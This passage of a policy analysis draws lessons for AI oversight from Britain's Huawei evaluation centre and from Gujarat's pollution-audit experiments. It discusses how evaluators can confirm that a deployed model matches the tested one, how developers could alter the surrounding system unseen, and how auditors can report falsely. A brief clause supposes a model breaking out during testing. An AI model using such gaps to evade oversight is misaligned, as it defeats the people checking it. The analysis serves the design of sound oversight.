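Darroch's review led to an Oversight Board, which began work in early 2014. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Operators and government departments also had seats. The board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could make the decision. GCHQ also led the appointment of senior managers at the Huawei evaluation centre.

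The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes the other safeguards. All permanent staff needed the clearance that intelligence officers hold, and new recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for it. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave. The NCSC reviewed the centre's technical competence each year. Ernst & Young, an accounting firm paid by the government, checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre's budget, hiring, reports or choice of tests.

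The auditors found mostly small lapses. In 2019, for example, Huawei saw three reports before the NCSC or the operators did, and was late delivering five of the 30 pieces of hardware requested from it, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). But the audit did not cover the quality of the tests, access to the centre's building and computers, or whether the arrangement was a good idea. The NCSC did assess the tests, but it also led the government's dealings with Huawei and so had a reason to present the arrangement as a success. It called the discovery of serious defects "an indication of the model working properly".

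The best evidence of the centre's independence is how harshly it criticised the company that owned it.

### What an inspection could find

The centre examined both single products and whole networks built from several Huawei products. It completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, and the NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. It normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw mattered nationally, it could withhold the details from Huawei until British operators had protected their networks, and it did so in 2019.

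Even so, it could not prove that a product was safe. GCHQ had told Parliament in 2008 that it was "just impossible to go through that much code" and be sure of finding everything. Finding a flaw also did not show whether it was deliberate. Darroch's review concluded that mistakes could explain the flaws found by 2013, but a capable saboteur would try to make a deliberate flaw look like a mistake.

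The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* says the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors", or hidden ways in. That overstates the report's findings, because the NCSC gave its opinion only on the defects the centre had found, and for most products the centre could not confirm that it had inspected the right code.

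### Binary equivalence

Programmers write software as source code, which engineers can read. Tools such as compilers turn it into a binary, the file a machine runs. The centre inspected source code in Banbury, but operators installed binaries that Huawei had built in China.

"Binary equivalence" is a check that the source code the centre inspects matches the software Huawei releases. The centre needs the complete source code and the same tools that Huawei used to build its own binary. It then compares that binary with Huawei's official release, which should also be the version in the operator's network. The files need not be identical, because a time stamp can differ without changing what the software does, but engineers must be able to explain every difference.

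Suppose the source code inspected in Banbury blocks further attempts after three wrong passwords, but Huawei built the installed version from an older copy without this limit. The inspectors would correctly report that the source code was sound, but an attacker could still keep guessing passwords on the installed equipment.

The centre worked on this check for most of a decade.

| Year | What happened |
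|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt failed because Huawei had sent only the source code for features that British operators had bought |
| 2016 | Huawei promised the full code and build environments |
| 2017 | Huawei delivered the code, but its build process did not give repeatable results; after much work, one of four pilot products did |
| 2018 | No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked |
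| 2019 | The centre verified eight builds, but as a special project |
| 2020 | Huawei supplied eight matching builds and was due to extend this to all network products sold in Britain from December |

The causes were ordinary engineering problems. Huawei's engineers built software on virtual machines (simulated computers) that still contained material from earlier jobs. Some of their tools could produce different output from the same code, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board questioned whether the project was worth continuing before Huawei had rebuilt the whole build process.

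The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, pointed out that much of the centre's testing might therefore be irrelevant to the products in British networks. This is a fair criticism of the source code reviews, though even a match between the reviewed code and the deployed software would not have shown that the code was good. But the centre also analysed some binaries directly and tested equipment in replicas of operators' networks, and those results did not depend on a match.

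### Seventy copies of one component

Much of the code was poor. In 2018 the centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four releases, plus 304 partial copies. If someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and fix every affected copy. The newer version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

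The inspectors also looked at how the software copied data in memory. An unsafe copying function does not check whether the data fits the space available, and attackers can use the overflow to take control of a machine. Huawei's own rules required safe functions, but in some places programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called the unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

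An official who reviewed only Huawei's paperwork would have found a sensible coding standard, mandatory since 2013. Engineers with access to the code discovered that programmers were not following it. This is a real example of the sham plan in the earlier numerical illustration, and without such engineers officials would have had almost no chance of recognising it.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

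The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, concluded that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". The board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reached a similar conclusion. Both conclusions were generous, because the centre had not yet matched any product's source code to its binary.

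In July 2018 the board lowered its verdict to "only limited assurance". It cited the failure to trace source code through to the installed software, and outdated components that their suppliers would soon stop supporting. In 2019 it kept that verdict and reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. It added that British networks were not necessarily more vulnerable than the year before, because operators who knew about the flaws could plan around them.

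The inspectors could not make Huawei fix the underlying problems. GCHQ first demanded proper control of software versions and build tools in 2010. The centre described continuing failures in 2016. Huawei rejected its findings, but later work confirmed them. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board saw no credible plan. The board also had no control over what operators bought.

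Huawei did make specific repairs when the NCSC insisted. After the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment in 2019, Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that switched off other protections. Problems with old hardware took longer to fix. The NCSC discovered in 2017 that many circuit boards used an operating system close to the end of its support, but work to fix the networks did not begin for 18 months. At the start of 2021, a quarter of the affected boards still needed attention, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*.

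### Why Britain changed its mind in 2020

In January 2020 the government decided to let operators keep using high-risk suppliers under restrictions. One condition for Huawei was that the centre continue its work. On 14 July the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027, and the NCSC advised them to stop buying certain products.

The technical verdict was the same in both months, but American sanctions had changed in between. In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology. A year later it tightened its rules on products made abroad with that technology. Huawei was already replacing American components, so the centre faced unfamiliar hardware that would be harder to inspect. The NCSC said it feared that it and the centre could no longer provide sufficient assurance for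 some products.

The sanctions were therefore the immediate cause of the ban, though Huawei's poor engineering probably mattered too. A company with orderly, repeatable builds would have been easier to reassess after a change of parts. American pressure on allies may also have influenced ministers, who would have found a technical reason easier to defend in public. Ministers had known about the engineering findings for at least 18 months without imposing a ban, so those findings did not lead to it by themselves.

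Huawei's ownership of the centre also became a problem under the sanctions. The centre was part of Huawei's British company, so the Entity List covered it too, and it had trouble obtaining testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate subsidiary that was not on the list. The same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The state therefore had less control than its right to approve the programme implied. The HCSEC Oversight Board insisted that no contract should limit the NCSC's choice in this way.

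### New duties for operators, and a regulator to enforce them

The Telecommunications (Security) Act, passed in November 2021, requires network operators to identify and reduce security risks and to prepare for breaches. The government writes a code of practice with the NCSC's advice, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the duties. Ministers can also restrict the use of equipment from suppliers they consider a threat to national security.

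The Act makes operators responsible for the equipment they buy. The government expected this to raise standards among all suppliers, including the many whose code no British centre had inspected. The Act also made the NCSC's advice hard for operators to ignore, while leaving the NCSC as a technical authority with no power to punish. It is a precedent for splitting the work on AI between the AI Security Institute and a separate regulator.

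Ofcom still needs engineers who can tell whether an operator's account of its defences is true, and they are hard to hire. The centre, which had about 40 posts, lost six people in 2019, and the board warned that demand for such specialists exceeded supply. The board also expected hiring to be difficult in 2021, the year Ofcom received its new role. A detailed code makes Ofcom's task easier, and Ofcom can ask the NCSC for help. But the American pipeline regulator had similar help from CISA in 2021 and still struggled to check that companies were following its orders.

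Politics and legal limits explain the timing of the Act better than expertise does. GCHQ understood the risk from the start, and in 2013 the committee called the state's powers ineffective. Expertise probably influenced the content of the rules more than their timing, because the NCSC had spent a decade learning what bad telecoms software looks like.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

An evaluator of an AI model also has to know that customers use the model it tested. Part of this check is easier than establishing binary equivalence, because the evaluator can test the finished weights and doesn't have to repeat the build. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. If the fingerprint of the file on the developer's servers matches the one from the test, the weights are the same.

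But a model's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, the filters around it and the tools it can use, and developers can change all of these without changing the weights. A developer might also save money by serving a compressed version of the model, which would have a different fingerprint and could behave slightly differently. The evaluator would need a record of the whole system, quick notice of changes, and some way to confirm what the servers were running. An evaluator who tests the model over the internet cannot get these without the developer's cooperation.

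Inspectors with access to a model's weights cannot read them as they read Huawei's source code. They can find dangerous behaviour by testing, but they may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Retraining the model from its original data to look for tampering would cost about as much as the original training and might not produce the same weights.

A government could ask each frontier developer to host a centre like the one in Banbury, but it would need many more specialists than most AI regulators have. The Banbury centre had 38 staff for one manufacturer at the end of 2018, as many as the EU's AI safety unit had in 2026 for all the developers it oversees. The government would also do better to make each centre a separate company from the start, with a contract that lets officials choose what it tests.

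## Private auditors as a substitute for public experts

The Banbury centre needed 38 specialists to examine one manufacturer, more than most AI regulators could spare for a single developer. A government without enough specialists can require companies to hire outside auditors, which six American companies have already promised to do under the White House Accord. An auditor with the skill the government lacks may still write a flattering report, because the company being audited pays for the audit. Economists tested a remedy for this conflict of interest on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

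### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's pollution board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants with a high potential to pollute, because the board's own inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the board.

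Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed an inaccurate report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

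The researchers and the board randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time), enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days later. Auditors knew about these re-checks but not where they would happen.
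- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, while few of the colleges' readings were. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

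The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. The study's figures imply that auditors went from reporting roughly a third of real violations to about six in seven. The board achieved this without hiring more inspectors. In the earlier numerical example, such an improvement would greatly raise the regulator's chance of recognising a sham.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones. So the auditors knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to report it honestly under the old rules. A government that only certifies auditors' skills may end up with a system like Gujarat's old one.

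### Cleaner plants, where the board was strict

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of this gap, and limiting the weight of extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

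The board's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed, although reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. They also warn that, over time, the colleges might start to collude with the auditors. The board had help from the economists, who assigned the auditors, and a permanent scheme would need officials who could do that and score the auditors' accuracy.

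### Where inspectors choose to look

The same four economists ran a second experiment alongside the first and reported it in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The board doubled its inspections of randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen to make. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the economists estimated that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would.

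The factor of three depends on the model, but the direction is plausible, because officials who deal with hundreds of plants have more chance to learn which ones to worry about than an auditor who sees only a few. Random re-checks are therefore a good way to keep auditors honest, but officials' judgment helps in finding the most dangerous companies. A government could lose that judgment if it left all the checking to private firms.

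### Ball's licensed private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a market in which private bodies regulate AI developers. A legislature would set up a commission to license these bodies. Each would write its own safety and security standards and audit its developers once a year. A developer could choose any licensed body, or none. People harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's models could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a break-out during testing.

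Ball prefers private bodies because he worries that agencies adopt new technology slowly, that Congress underfunds them, and that industries threatened by AI would lobby a central regulator to hold it back. He worries less about a shortage of recruits, and acknowledges that the British and American AI institutes hired able people.

Under Ball's proposal, developers would choose the private body that certifies them, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. As a safeguard, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its legal protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body. But the commission would have to notice that a body was lax and then be willing to punish companies that had done nothing wrong. It would probably hesitate if most frontier developers used the same body.

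Ball's proposal would also give private bodies more authority than Gujarat gave its auditors. In Gujarat, the law set the limits on pollution and auditors only measured it. Ball's private bodies would decide how much security is enough, including which attackers a developer must withstand. They would know little more about foreign intelligence services than the developers do, unless an agency briefed them. The liability shield offered as a reward is also poorly suited to preventing theft. Because a thief is not a customer, the shield might not cover harm done with a stolen model.

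### A clearing house for auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, proposes a system closer to the one that worked in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, pay them with fees from developers that opt in, and assign one to each audit, so developers would no longer pick their own auditors.

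The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so the government should oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing itself. But the government would also oversee the clearing house, so a president who could pressure a testing agency could presumably also pressure the people who choose the auditors.

The opt-in fee is another weak point, because a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to opt in. In Gujarat, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, even though audits were compulsory and a plant that filed none risked losing its water and electricity. The researchers suspected that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file.

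Both proposals leave government with work that takes technical skill.

| Job | Ball's commission | The clearing house | What officials need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Reviews each private body's technical ability and renews its licence | Accredits auditors against minimum standards | What a competent test looks like, well enough to reject a polished applicant |
| Assigning | No role, since developers choose | Matches auditors to audits | Which auditors can handle a given system, and which have ties to its developer |
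| Re-checking | Investigates bodies that may have been negligent | Oversees the auditing firms | How to repeat part of an audit and explain a different result |

These jobs need far fewer people than the audits themselves. British bank regulators already do something similar when they supervise hired attackers. But Ball's commission would consist of senior figures, such as the director of NIST and the head of the White House science office, plus outside appointees. Their engineering advisers would depend on funding from the same legislature that Ball expects to underfund a regulator. Officials who never test anything may also lose the skill to judge tests, a danger that arose when manufacturers' staff certified aircraft.

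Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, would keep more of the work in government. He helped establish the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company. He thinks the effort needed evaluators working inside and alongside the developers, but the team lacked the money and access for this. He wants Congress to pay for such a team now. He also objects to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the developers, because a central fund does little for independence if the companies being tested control it.

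### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a private nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has since obtained much of the access that Taylor wanted for officials. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models. Anthropic then gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access".

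The assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not how well the company guards its weights. It is still a useful test of private auditing because a security auditor would need similar access and face similar limits.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

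That is about half a year of one person's time. Repeating it at six developers every year would occupy three or four people, and the EU's AI safety unit has 38. A government could therefore do this kind of work with a small team, if it could recruit the right researchers and developers had to open their records. A full security audit would take longer.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

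Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered. The missing material includes an analysis of what might slow the acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI).

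Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is good when applied to competitors but weak when applied to officials. British regulators can demand both the draft and final reports of a test on a bank. An AI regulator with the same right would need staff who could understand the reports and keep them secure.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public version of the report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged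 that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR could make that criticism only because it had both versions and understood the numbers. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

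An evaluator can criticise a company that voluntarily gave it access. METR had less at stake than an audit firm in Gujarat because it did not depend on Anthropic's fees, though it could lose its access. A commercial auditor under the Accord could lose both the fees and the access.

Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and that attackers had probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that held detailed accounts of several developers' defences would be a more attractive target, so a licensing body should examine the auditor's own security as well as its skill.

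Interviews like METR's are useful only if employees talk freely. Companies need rules about confidential information, even with evaluators they have invited in, but employees who are unsure what those rules allow may say very little. California's whistleblower protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to private evaluators. A law that relied on private evaluators would have to state what employees may tell them and protect employees who speak to them within those limits.

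### Re-checking a test with no agreed answer

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. METR's estimates varied widely with the method of analysis, so a second evaluator's estimate of 1.3 would not have shown that METR was careless, and a dishonest auditor could report a false figure within that range without being detected. Paying for accuracy might even do harm, because auditors who earned more for agreeing with the re-checker would have a reason to guess the re-checker's opinion and leave out their own unusual findings.

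The small number of AI developers makes it harder for a regulator to learn which auditors it can trust. If six developers each had one audit a year and the regulator had a 20% chance of re-checking each audit, it would re-check about one a year. It would have to repeat part of nearly every audit to find out.

Two inspectors should agree on some security checks, such as whether a former employee's account still works or whether a server lacks an important update, and the methods used in Gujarat would suit these checks well. A simulated break-in gives a clear result only if it succeeds. If the testers copy a dummy file out of the protected network, the defences failed, but if they don't, either the defences were good or the testers lacked skill.

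A regulator could test private auditors by planting known weaknesses in a copy of a developer's system and counting how many the auditors find. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman (2012) on a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the person on watch reports it. Planting weaknesses would measure an auditor's performance even where there is no agreed way to measure the developer's security. The regulator would need skilled engineers to design realistic weaknesses, and an intelligence agency's help to imitate those a foreign state would exploit.

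Assigning auditors and paying them centrally are the parts of the experiment that carry over best, because neither requires an agreed measure. Random assignment would achieve less with a handful of qualified evaluators than with Gujarat's 30 to 40 audit firms, and each evaluator would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they have a lot to learn about a client.

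Honest audit reports led to cleaner factories only where the owners feared the pollution board. Under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and no official has a duty to act on them. An honest auditor could report the same weak defence every year without anyone making the company fix it.
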